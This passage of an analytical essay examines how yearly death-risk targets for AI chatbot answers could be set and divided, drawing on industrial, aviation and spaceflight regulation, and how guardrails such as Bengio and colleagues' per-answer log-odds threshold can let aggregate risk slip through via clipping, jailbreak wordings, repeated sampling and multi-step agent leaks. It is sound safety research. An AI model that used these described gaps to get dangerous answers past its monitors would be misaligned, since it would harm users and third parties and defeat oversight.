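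For a chatbot, one such person might be a patient with a serious illness who asks 20 medical questions a day. At 7,300 answers a year, the patient's risk has to average less than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per answer to stay within the yearly target. Another might be a person in a suicidal crisis who talks to the chatbot every night for months. A third might never use the chatbot but live with somebody who does. The number of answers a person receives is a poor guide to their exposure. A programmer can receive 20,000 answers about code and run almost no risk, while a patient who receives 100 answers about drug doses, each with a one in 10 million chance of being fatal, runs ten times the yearly target.

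### Evidence from chatbot use

Some of the clearest public evidence that some users face more danger than others concerns suicide. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR still used that share in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) to calculate that more than 1.35 million of 900 million users had such conversations each week. Among 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million people.

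OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If each message receives one answer, that is 500 million out of a trillion answers a year, five times the share of one in 10,000 assumed in the previous section for risky answers of every kind. But many replies to these messages carry no extra risk, and some may save lives. For those that do, *e* is negative and withholding the answer would do harm. OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people in this situation to helplines and other professional help.

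Other groups of users may also be unusually vulnerable. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the shares would count them more than once.

These estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag people who are not at risk. Suppose 0.05% of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share. Even the clinicians who rated the chatbot's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

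Reports of actual deaths show why the size of the group matters. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* count, from October 2026, of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting that followed long ChatGPT conversations the year before. The count doesn't establish that the conversations caused the deaths, and it includes only cases that came to light. But suppose ChatGPT caused all seven suicides and no others. The risk across 900 million users would be about one in 130 million, far below the target. If the same 1.35 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week of the year, and all seven deaths were among them, the risk within that group would be about five in a million, five times the target. If the people were different every week, the group would number about 70 million and its risk would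 be one in 10 million. The weekly figures are consistent with either case, so even with an exact count of deaths the group's risk would be uncertain by a factor of about fifty.

NPR describes a 29-year-old American woman who died by suicide in early 2025 and had been confiding for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist named Harry. The exchange ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and neither her parents nor her human therapist knew how serious her condition was. It is hard to know what part the chatbot played in her death. But someone exposed in this way receives many answers on the same dangerous subject within a short time, and the danger may not be apparent from any one of them. OpenAI says that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

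Safety tests look less reassuring for a person who has many conversations about self-harm. In long simulated conversations on the subject, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. At those rates, a person who received 500 responses would get about five that broke the policies, compared with about 70 from the earlier model. The real numbers could be lower, because simulated tests are not a sample of ordinary use, and a response can break a policy without endangering anyone.

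People also vary in how much time they spend using AI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers figures OpenAI reported in October 2026. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. A three-hour session is at least twelve times the daily average. The figures don't show how many of the long sessions were about anything dangerous, but a designer who based the hypothetical teenager on the average would leave out the teenagers who have them.

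Companies can give a vulnerable group a stricter version of the system, as OpenAI has done with its teenage mode. HSE's planning advice similarly applies different criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes. The protection depends on the system recognising the group and on the safeguards working. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested more than a dozen teenage accounts and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked to parents' accounts long enough for the controls to be active.

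### Risks to the user and risks to others

The people who died by suicide in the *Wall Street Journal* count had used the chatbot, whereas a mass shooting kills people who may never have used it. People tend to judge these two kinds of risk differently. HSE cites research showing that people's view of a danger depends on how well they understand it, how fairly it is distributed, how much they can control their exposure, and whether they chose to take the risk. People will willingly take high risks, but they are much less tolerant of risks that others impose on them, unless they think those risks are negligible.

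There are good reasons for a safety criterion to treat users who choose a risk differently from people whom other users harm. A climber who asks for the route up a mountain benefits from the answer and can decide not to climb, whereas someone poisoned by a user with the chatbot's help gets no benefit and has no say. For similar reasons, HSE sets stricter upper limits for the public than for workers. But its one-in-a-million boundary is the same for both, so the framework has no ready-made higher target for risks that a chatbot's users choose to run.

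A single cutoff for total expected deaths can produce odd results. Suppose the answer about the mountain route adds a risk of five in 10 million to the climber and none to anyone else, while an answer explaining how to disable a lorry's speed limiter adds one in 10 million to the driver and two in 10 million to other people on the road. A cutoff of four in 10 million would withhold the first answer and release the second, though many people would prefer the opposite. A designer could get the opposite result by estimating the risk to the person who asked separately from the expected deaths among everyone else, and by setting a stricter cutoff for deaths among others.

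It is often unclear whether a user has really chosen a risk. A climber knows that mountains are dangerous, but someone who chooses to take a drug may not realize that the dose the AI gave them could be wrong. A suicidal crisis can impair judgement, so treating self-harm as an ordinary voluntary risk would be wrong and would loosen the limit for some of the people who most need protection. The separate estimates therefore shouldn't automatically lead to a more lenient cutoff for the user's own risk.

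Britain also regulates dangers that people choose. HSE notes that the state often regulates activities such as bungee jumping so that nobody is needlessly put at risk. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. Three years later Britain began licensing companies that offer certain adventure activities, even though the past risk of death was low and regulators normally kept licensing for much greater hazards such as explosives and asbestos. The public expected a very high standard of care from organisations that provide such activities for young people. A similar expectation could apply to a chatbot that teenagers use, even when the only person in danger is the teenager who asked.

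### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk treats 8,200 separate deaths a year the same as one disaster a year that kills 8,200 people, provided that everyone has the same chance of being killed. It would even allow a disaster that killed 8.2 million people once in a thousand years, on average. HSE tells its inspectors that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which limits their probability to one in 5,000 a year. A disaster that killed 8,200 people every year would be 5,000 times too frequent under that criterion. The criterion is for major industrial sites, but a designer could borrow the method and set a second limit on the probability that the system's answers lead to an event that kills at least 50 people. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues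 could apply such a limit fairly directly, because the Predictor estimates the probability of yes-or-no statements such as "at least 50 people die in one event".

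## Dividing one yearly limit among many uses and sources

The worked example allows AI answers to cause 8,200 deaths a year worldwide. Several companies release those answers, which can do several kinds of harm, and the number of answers grows every year. Somebody therefore has to decide how to divide the allowance among companies, kinds of harm and individual answers. Engineers in aviation, chemical plants and spaceflight have faced similar decisions. Their methods differ most in what happens to the total risk when the activity grows.

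### Aviation

Regulators of large aeroplanes allow each catastrophic failure of the aircraft's systems an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The reasoning appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aeroplanes. It has four steps:

1. Historical evidence suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes (10⁻⁶ per hour).
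2. Failures of the aeroplane's systems, such as its electrical supply, accounted for about 10% of these accidents. A new design should do no worse, so the limit for all its systems together is one serious accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).
3. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that limit without analysing all its systems together. To avoid this, regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic. A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more failures bring about, such as the loss of all control over the aeroplane's pitch.
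4. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

EASA says that regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the method to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators first set only a total limit, 10⁻⁷. They found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard to check that total, so they assumed 100 conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde numbers since.

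These limits are per hour of flight, but they can be converted to a person's yearly risk. Someone who flies ten hours a year, on aeroplanes that only just meet the 10⁻⁷ limit, has a one in a million chance per year of being in a serious accident caused by a system failure. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year has an 80 in a million chance. The risk of death is lower, since people survive some serious accidents. The occasional passenger's risk matches HSE's figure by coincidence, because the aviation regulators started from accident records, not from a tolerable risk to one person. The International Federation of Airworthiness compares the older rate of one fatal accident per million hours with a life of 100 years, or roughly 876,000 hours.

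The limit for each condition controls the total only if the assumed number of conditions, 100, is about right. If an aeroplane had 200 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause twice as many accidents as intended. Even with 100, the total can be substantial. Suppose 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average, which fits the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. But 100 such conditions would cause nine catastrophes on average.

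Besides meeting the probability limits, aircraft designers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA says that its values are not goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aeroplanes designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service. An AI company that divided its yearly limit in the same way could not use this record to justify its own values.

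Aviation also leaves some dangers out of the calculation. The FAA's definition of the outside events that designers must consider, such as lightning and bird strikes, excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. The FAA could not determine probabilities for evacuation equipment because so many factors can lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI company could not leave out intentional acts so easily, because helping somebody make a weapon is one of the main harms a guardrail is meant to prevent.

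### Safety systems in chemical plants

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses a calculation closer to the one for AI answers. Consider a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Each occasion on which the system has to act is a *demand*. An explosion requires both a demand and a failure to act, so, when demands are rare,

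allowed probability of failure per demand = tolerable explosions per year / demands per year

Suppose the plant's owner wants to keep the yearly risk to the most exposed worker below one in 100,000. The worker spends a tenth of the year near the reactor, and an explosion would kill anybody there. The owner can therefore tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. If the pressure gets too high once every five years, the safety system can fail with probability at most 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005 per demand, or one failure in 2,000 demands. The standard sorts safety systems into four *safety integrity levels*, each covering a tenfold range of reliability. This system would be in the third level, which runs from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000.

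The number of demands plays the same part here as the number of answers in the formula for AI. If the pressure gets too high twice as often, the designer has to halve the allowed probability of failure.

When there is more than one demand a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. To see why, suppose the shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once every 1,000 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the valve is faulty 0.05% of the time. With one demand every five years, there is one explosion every 10,000 years on average, which is the owner's limit.

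With 100 demands a year, explosions happen about once in 1,000 years, because the valve develops a fault only that often and each fault causes one explosion when a demand follows within days. More demands would barely change this rate, so multiplying them by the same 0.05% would wrongly predict an explosion every 20 years. To get back to one explosion in 10,000 years, the designer has to limit faults to one in 10,000 years, which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

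A chatbot's guardrail judges billions of answers a day, and some of its mistakes may be independent of one another, as when it slightly underestimates the harm of one answer and slightly overestimates that of the next. A limit per answer suits these mistakes, and their total grows with the number of answers. Other mistakes last, such as when somebody discovers a wording that gets dangerous answers past the guardrail, which works until the company notices and fixes the flaw.

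A lasting flaw does more damage here than in the reactor example, because an explosion immediately reveals the faulty valve, while a user who finds a wording that gets past the guardrail has a reason to keep it secret or share it only with friends. Suppose two such flaws appear each year, each stays open for ten days, and each lets out 1,000 dangerous answers a day, with 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per answer. Together they would cause two expected deaths a year. Fixing each flaw in five days would halve that number, while lowering the cutoff might make no difference to answers that the guardrail misjudges completely.

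### Rocket launches and re-entries

A risk limit must apply to a stated period or event. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a text on space safety, describes risk as a measure of consequence and probability over "a specified interval of exposure". US rules for commercial spaceflight, in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), apply their limits to one launch or one re-entry.

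For each launch, the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed one in 10,000, and the probability that any one member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed one in a million. People working at neighbouring operations have looser limits of two in 10,000 for the group and one in 100,000 for an individual. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths, so these limits are somewhat stricter than the same limits on deaths alone.

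The one-in-a-million limit applies to each launch, so the yearly risk depends on the number of launches. If a spaceport launches once a year, a neighbour's risk of becoming a casualty is at most one in a million. If it launches 100 times and exposes the same neighbour to the full limit each time, the yearly risk is one in 10,000, the level at which HSE starts to treat a yearly risk of death to the public as unacceptable. Different launches may endanger different people, but the regulation's safety criteria set no yearly total, so they don't require anyone to check.

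The total also depends on where one event ends and the next begins. For an orbital launch, one set of limits covers the flight from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit, and separate limits of the same size cover its return to Earth. For a suborbital flight, which comes back down without reaching orbit, one set covers the whole trip. The limits therefore allow twice the expected casualties for an orbital launch and return as for a suborbital flight.

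Satellites illustrate the problem on a larger scale. The same one-in-10,000 figure is the usual US limit on expected casualties when an old satellite falls back to Earth. The year's total was small when few satellites came down. Companies now operate constellations of thousands of satellites, which they replace every few years, but the limit for each re-entry has stayed the same. If 50 satellites a year come down at the limit, the expected number of casualties is 0.005 a year. If 5,000 come down, it is 0.5, or one casualty every two years, although every operator complies. An operator that replaced one large satellite with ten small ones would also get ten allowances instead of one. (Small satellites burn up more completely, so the actual risk may fall.)

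The common risk standard for US test ranges, RCC 321, includes criteria for the total risk from a year's activity as well as for a single mission. Suppose a range allows 30 times the single-launch limit in a year. Thirty launches could each use the full limit, but 100 launches could average at most 30% of it. The average risk allowed per launch therefore falls as the range gets busier, which the licensing rules don't require.

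Another useful safeguard in the licensing rules requires operators to protect the public against failures with severe consequences. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties *if it happened*. An AI company could similarly estimate how many people would die if the guardrail failed on a particular subject. If the number was high, the company could remove the dangerous knowledge from the system or limit access to it, so that safety did not depend only on the guardrail's estimates.

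The industries' methods compare as follows.

| | Limit at the start | How regulators or designers divide it | Limit on the single item | Effect of doubling the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | One serious accident per million flight hours | 10% due to systems, then 100 failure conditions | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition | Twice as many accidents a year |
| Plant safety system, rare demands | Tolerable accidents per year | Number of demands per year | Probability of failure per demand | Allowed probability of failure halves |
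| Licensed rocket launches | One in 10,000 expected casualties per launch | No division | The same for every launch | Twice the expected casualties a year |

A fixed cutoff for AI answers would work like the limit on rocket launches. To work like the limit on the plant's safety system, the cutoff would have to change with the number of answers.

### When the number of answers grows

AI companies publish user counts more often than answer counts. In July 2025, OpenAI counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from roughly 700 million weekly users, and daily messages had risen more than fivefold in a year. That rate comes to about 940 billion messages a year, so one trillion answers a year was a realistic round figure for a single company in 2025.

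That message count is probably too low for 2026. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sends as many messages as the average user did in July 2025, the total is about 1.6 trillion a year, which reduces the allowed average from 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per answer to 5.1 × 10⁻⁹. This total still leaves out other companies' chatbots and the many programs that send questions to AI models automatically.

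Doubling the volume from one trillion to two trillion answers a year halves the allowed average risk per answer, to 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. If the company keeps its old cutoff and the new answers are as risky as the old ones, expected deaths rise from 8,200 to 16,400 a year, and the average person's yearly risk to two in a million. Under the same conditions, seven doublings would raise that risk to 128 in a million, above HSE's upper limit for the public. At the fivefold yearly growth that ChatGPT had around 2025, seven doublings would take about three years.

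The company could lower the cutoff to compensate. In the earlier case, where one answer in 10,000 is risky and the risks are spread on a logarithmic scale, the cutoff falls by slightly more than half, from 1.7 × 10⁻³ for a trillion answers to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ for two trillion.

Growth in traffic can also put a company over its limit within a single year. Suppose a company calculates its cutoff in January from a rate of one trillion answers a year, and the rate doubles steadily by December. It releases about 1.44 trillion answers during the year and causes about 11,800 expected deaths, 44% over the limit. If it had used December's rate, it would have caused about 5,900 expected deaths. A company whose traffic is growing quickly should therefore base the calculation on a forecast of the year's traffic, and err on the high side.

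These calculations assume that new answers are as dangerous as existing ones. If the extra trillion answers are all about spreadsheets, the number of risky answers stays at 100 million and the old cutoff still meets the target.

A fixed cutoff works better for harm to the person who asks than for harm to others. If a chatbot's number of users doubles and each asks as many questions as before, the average user's risk from the answers they get doesn't change. But people whom users might poison or attack now face twice as many potential attackers.

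A fixed hourly limit suits aviation reasonably well because passengers are exposed to system failures only during their own flights, and nobody can fly more than 8,760 hours a year. More flights by other people add little to a passenger's risk. But a chatbot's answer to one person can harm someone who never uses it, so the risk from chatbots has no such ceiling.

Companies also need a consistent definition of an answer. An AI agent that plans a trip might produce 50 outputs where a chatbot would give one reply. If a company counts each output as an answer, the number of answers rises fiftyfold and the average risk allowed per answer falls by the same factor, although planning the trip is no more dangerous. If the company keeps a fixed cutoff per output, the agent gets 50 allowances for one task. A limit for the whole task would avoid both problems, but the company would have to decide which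 outputs belong to the same task.

### Sharing the allowance among developers and harms

The aviation method can also divide the yearly allowance among companies and kinds of harm. Suppose a regulator allots one tenth of the one-in-a-million target to AI answers. It then divides this equally among five developers, and each developer divides its share equally among four kinds of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, wrong medical advice and encouragement of self-harm.

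| Stage | Allowed deaths a year | Average per answer, over one trillion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full target for everyone alive | 8,200 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One tenth for AI answers | 820 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One of five developers | 164 | 1.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One of four kinds of harm | 41 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The last figure, one expected death per 24 billion answers, is 200 times stricter than the first, since 10 × 5 × 4 = 200.

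A developer that used 4.1 × 10⁻¹¹ as the cutoff itself would withhold about 83 million of the 100 million risky answers in the earlier logarithmic case, compared with 58 million at a cutoff of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The additional 25 million refusals would prevent almost no deaths, because the developer would withhold the riskiest answers at either cutoff.

The final figure is also easy to misuse because it assumes that *each* developer releases one trillion answers. If the five developers release one trillion between them, each releases 200 billion, and dividing 41 deaths by 200 billion gives 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per answer, five times the final figure. A developer that used the final figure in this case would be dividing by five twice, once when sharing out the deaths and again by counting its competitors' answers as its own.

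The 41 deaths allowed for medical advice are also spread over all trillion answers, including those about poetry. If only one answer in 100 concerns medicine, the medical answers can average 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ deaths each. It is safer to divide the deaths among the kinds of harm first, and then average each share over only the answers that could cause that kind of harm.

The one tenth for AI answers has weaker support than aviation's 10%, which regulators took from accident records. Nobody has comparable records for AI. HSE applies one in a million to each source of danger separately, so its framework doesn't require AI answers to share the figure with cars or factories. A regulator might still want to reserve most of the target for AI that does more than answer questions, such as software that drives cars or controls machinery. The fraction would be a policy choice, and choosing one half instead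 of one tenth would allow five times as many deaths.

Equal shares are also harder to justify for developers than for failure conditions. Suppose the five developers release 600, 200, 100, 70 and 30 billion answers a year. If each is allotted 164 deaths, the largest has to keep its average risk of death per answer below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest can go up to 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, twenty times higher. People who use the smallest developer's system could then be exposed to much more dangerous answers. Small developers may also have the least money for safety.

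The regulator could instead divide the yearly limit in proportion to the number of answers each developer gives, so that all developers have the same average limit per answer, 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. However, a developer could then add harmless answers to increase its share and use the extra allowance for dangerous ones. Dividing the limit in proportion to risky answers would be worse, because it would reward the developers with the most dangerous traffic. For most purposes, a common average with separate limits for each kind of harm seems the better compromise.

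New companies also make the limit harder to divide. If a sixth developer enters the market, equal shares fall from 164 deaths to about 137, and someone must have the authority to make the existing five tighten their cutoffs. Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA assesses each type of aeroplane separately against a rate per flight hour. A new manufacturer doesn't affect the others' limits, and the FAA doesn't have to add up the risk from all types, but it accepts that the number of accidents can rise as people fly more.

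Giving each kind of harm an equal share also doesn't account for how many people a single event could kill. Aviation regulators set lower limits for more severe outcomes. The maximum probability per flight hour is about 10⁻⁷ for a failure condition that could kill a few passengers and 10⁻⁹ for one that could kill many. An AI regulator could likewise give biological weapons a much smaller share than medical advice.

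Any list of harms will also be incomplete. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a growing number of lists of AI harms, but say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. They add that what an advanced system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with. If a fifth harm caused as many deaths as each of the four listed, the developer would cause 205 deaths instead of 164.

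The developer could prepare for this by dividing its allowance of 164 deaths into five shares of about 33 and leaving one unallocated. Aviation's assumption of 100 failure conditions also leaves a margin if most aeroplanes have fewer, but a developer that reserves a share can see how much remains for unexpected harms. The developer also has to fix the total before dividing the harms more finely. Otherwise, an analyst who split "wrong medical advice" into advice for adults and advice for children could double the allowance for the same answers.

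### What counts as one source

All of these figures depend on what the yearly target applies to. A regulator could treat all AI answers as one source of risk, or treat each company or each model as a separate source with its own one-in-a-million limit. If five companies with ten models each used their full allowance, the combined yearly risk could reach five in a million under per-company limits and 50 in a million under per-model limits.

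| What counts as one source | Number of sources | Deaths allowed a year | Yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI answers | 1 | 8,200 | 1 in a million |
| Each company | 5 | 41,000 | 5 in a million |
| Each model | 50 | 410,000 | 50 in a million |

Treating each model as a source allows a risk of one in 20,000 per person, half of HSE's upper limit for the public. It also lets a company increase its allowance by releasing another model or giving an updated model a new name.

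HSE's proposed limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people applies to a "single major industrial activity", meaning one whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one site, or a pipeline across the country. A company therefore can't divide its plant into separate tanks and claim the full limit for each. The closest equivalent for AI is all the systems that one company runs, which would rule out a separate limit for each model.

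HSE also notes that people can usually trace a danger to more remote causes. For example, someone could argue that the real danger in a warehouse storing a flammable liquid is the liquid itself. HSE still finds it useful to assess the storage, because that directs attention to practical precautions, such as storing less of the liquid or using a safer one. By the same reasoning, the company is a good choice of source for a per-answer cutoff, because it can change the guardrail, the model and the users' access, while no single organisation can adjust all the AI in the world.

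If the limit applies to each company, the total risk grows with the number of companies. A former ExxonMobil engineer makes a related distinction in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He estimates very roughly that the highest yearly risk industry routinely accepts from a single source is a one in 10,000 chance of one death. He compares this with experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but cautions that those estimates cover the whole field, not necessarily one project in one year. He also says that he left out the effect of adding several risks together, which can be large. A worker exposed to ten sources at his figure would face a yearly risk of one in 1,000, which is HSE's upper limit for workers.

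HSE says the boundaries it uses to assess risks are generally much broader than those it expects employers to use. An AI regulator could similarly assess the total risk from all companies' answers, while each company limited the risk from its own. If the total approached the target, the regulator would reduce every company's share. Companies would have to report their estimates in a common form, and the regulator would have to allow for people who ask several systems the same question.

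Even the boundary around one company is sometimes unclear. Ziosi and colleagues say that organisations need to define the boundaries of an AI system before they can manage its risks, and that the definition must cover the models and data, the organisation itself and later uses by others. Suppose a health app sends its users' questions to a model run by a large AI company. The AI company's guardrail checks each answer, but the app may know the patient's age and medical history. Unless the two firms agree on who counts the answer, its risk may be counted twice or not at all. The simplest rule is to count the answer once, against the company whose guardrail releases or blocks it, and to require the app to pass on any information that affects the risk.

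That rule fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can then neither count the answers nor withhold the dangerous ones. The decision to publish is its last chance to control the risk, so a regulator would have to compare the developer's allowance with the expected deaths from all the copies over all the years people might use them. A model with 100 expected deaths a year would fit within a yearly share of 164, but the expected total over ten years would be 1,000, and the developer could not withdraw the copies if the regulator later reduced that share.

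## How the risks of separate answers add up

Converting a yearly target to a per-answer cutoff means adding up the expected deaths from each answer, *e*, to get the yearly total. But a guardrail estimates risk for one answer at a time, and the sum of its estimates can differ from the number of deaths the answers cause together. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues therefore set one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment.

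### Limits for one answer and for the whole deployment

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, *H*, by at least the guardrail's per-answer threshold, α, compared with withholding it. This comparison assumes that the system treats all other questions the same way whether or not it releases this answer.

The deployment-level limit, A_safe, applies to everything the system releases. It caps the rise in the log-odds of *H* when people run the guarded system instead of one that never answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if it would exceed this limit.

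A deployment can exceed A_safe even if every answer stays below α. Suppose α is 0.1, so one answer can multiply the odds of a disaster by up to 1.105. If each of 100 answers comes close to this limit, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million chance becomes a 2% chance.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. Their safety argument assumes that an ideal Predictor would keep the risk from the whole deployment below A_safe. They say that this does not follow from the rule for single answers, so it must be checked or assumed for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. For deployments of limited length, they suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, with either a fixed threshold for each release or an online risk budget that released answers use up. They leave the details to future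 work, along with budgets that reset after each episode and schedules that change α over time.

The fixed threshold becomes tiny at the scale of a popular chatbot. An A_safe of 0.7 allows the odds of *H* to double, but dividing it equally among a trillion answers allows each one a rise of only 7 × 10⁻¹³. Like a cutoff set at the average allowed risk, this threshold would block many answers that could be given without exceeding the overall limit.

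The paper's main theorem instead limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups Predictors by how closely they match the training target. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but say nobody can compute them directly in practice.

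The theorem covers Predictors whose errors fit together in a way that produces harm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. A yearly target has to cover all these cases. A wrong drug dose is usually an honest mistake, and a poisoning planned with the system's help is misuse. The guardrail might still withhold such answers, but the theorem sets no limit on the deaths they could cause.

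### Converting log-odds to yearly risk

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Someone with a 1% chance of dying within the year has odds of 1 to 99, and log-odds of about −4.6. An extra risk of one in a million raises the log-odds by about 10⁻⁴. If that extra risk is split equally among 1,000 answers during the year, each answer can raise the log-odds by about 10⁻⁷.

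For small changes, the conversion is

rise in probability ≈ *p* × (1 − *p*) × rise in log-odds

The same rise in log-odds therefore allows more extra risk for people already at higher risk, up to a baseline risk of one half. The table applies a yearly rise of 10⁻⁴ to HSE's published background risks and to a hypothetical patient with an even chance of surviving the year.

| Risk of death this year without the answers | Extra risk allowed |
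|---|---|
| One in 1,100 (British man of 20) | 0.09 in a million |
| One in 100 (average over a lifetime) | 1 in a million |
| One in 65 (British man of 60) | 1.5 in a million |
| One in 2 (gravely ill patient) | 25 in a million |

The patient could take on about 275 times as much extra risk as the young man. HSE's defence of its figure partly supports this, because HSE compared one in a million with the risks people already run. But HSE then applied the same figure to everybody. To do the same with log-odds, a designer would need a different α for each person, and would have to know the person's state of health to calculate it.

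Log-odds cause another difficulty when a harmful event is almost impossible without the answer. If the system withholds an answer, nobody can die from it, and an event with probability zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Bengio and colleagues avoid infinite values by *clipping*, which replaces any probability below a small number, ε, with ε and any probability above 1 − ε with 1 − ε.

Clipping can hide the risk that the yearly target is meant to limit. Suppose ε is one in a million, and an answer has a one in 2 million chance of killing somebody. The guardrail raises both this probability and the zero probability for withholding the answer to one in a million, so it calculates no difference between them. The answer's risk is about 60 times the average of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ per answer that the target allows in the example with everyone alive. If all trillion answers had a risk just below ε, they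 could kill nearly a million people a year without the guardrail detecting a rise in risk from any of them.

An answer with a risk of two in a million, however, would raise the clipped log-odds by 0.69, thousands of times more than 10⁻⁴. So when an event's baseline is near zero and α is small, ε itself becomes the cutoff. Bengio and colleagues give no value for ε, and anyone who used their rule to enforce a yearly target would have to choose it as carefully as α.

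Choosing a more common event, such as "this person dies this year from any cause", avoids the lower clip but requires very precise numbers. The Predictor expresses each probability as a binary number of fixed length. For the person with a 1% yearly risk and 1,000 answers, the allowed change from one answer is about one in a billion, which takes around 30 binary digits to show. The event also can't be "somebody in the world dies this year", because its probability is already practically 1 and no answer could raise it.

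### Small risks over many answers

An accurate guardrail can still allow a large total risk. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version that blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm was above a cutoff. A simulated agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in a "death" if a reward was too large. One guardrail, included for comparison, used the true probabilities. It almost eliminated deaths when the cutoff was low enough, but deaths were common at a cutoff of 0.1. If every action carried a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of death over 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

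*TRACE* (2026), a paper on the safety of long conversations, gives upper and lower limits on the chance of at least one unsafe reply. The upper limit is the sum of the chances at each turn, and it holds even when earlier turns influence later ones. As an example of the lower limit, if every turn has at least a one in 1,000 chance of an unsafe reply when all earlier replies were safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 turns safely is at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

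Repeating the same question has a similar effect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each one 10,000 times. Llama-3.2-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples reached 1,000 per request. A company that tests each question once could therefore miss most of the questions that will eventually get a harmful answer from a chatbot with a billion users.

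Limiting the average risk per step can also give a false impression of safety. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) call this a "control-unit mismatch" in *G-CARB*, which studies AI agents that use tools such as email. An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note, and later send the note to an outsider. If only the last of 50 steps leaks anything, 2% of the steps are harmful, but the certificate is still exposed.

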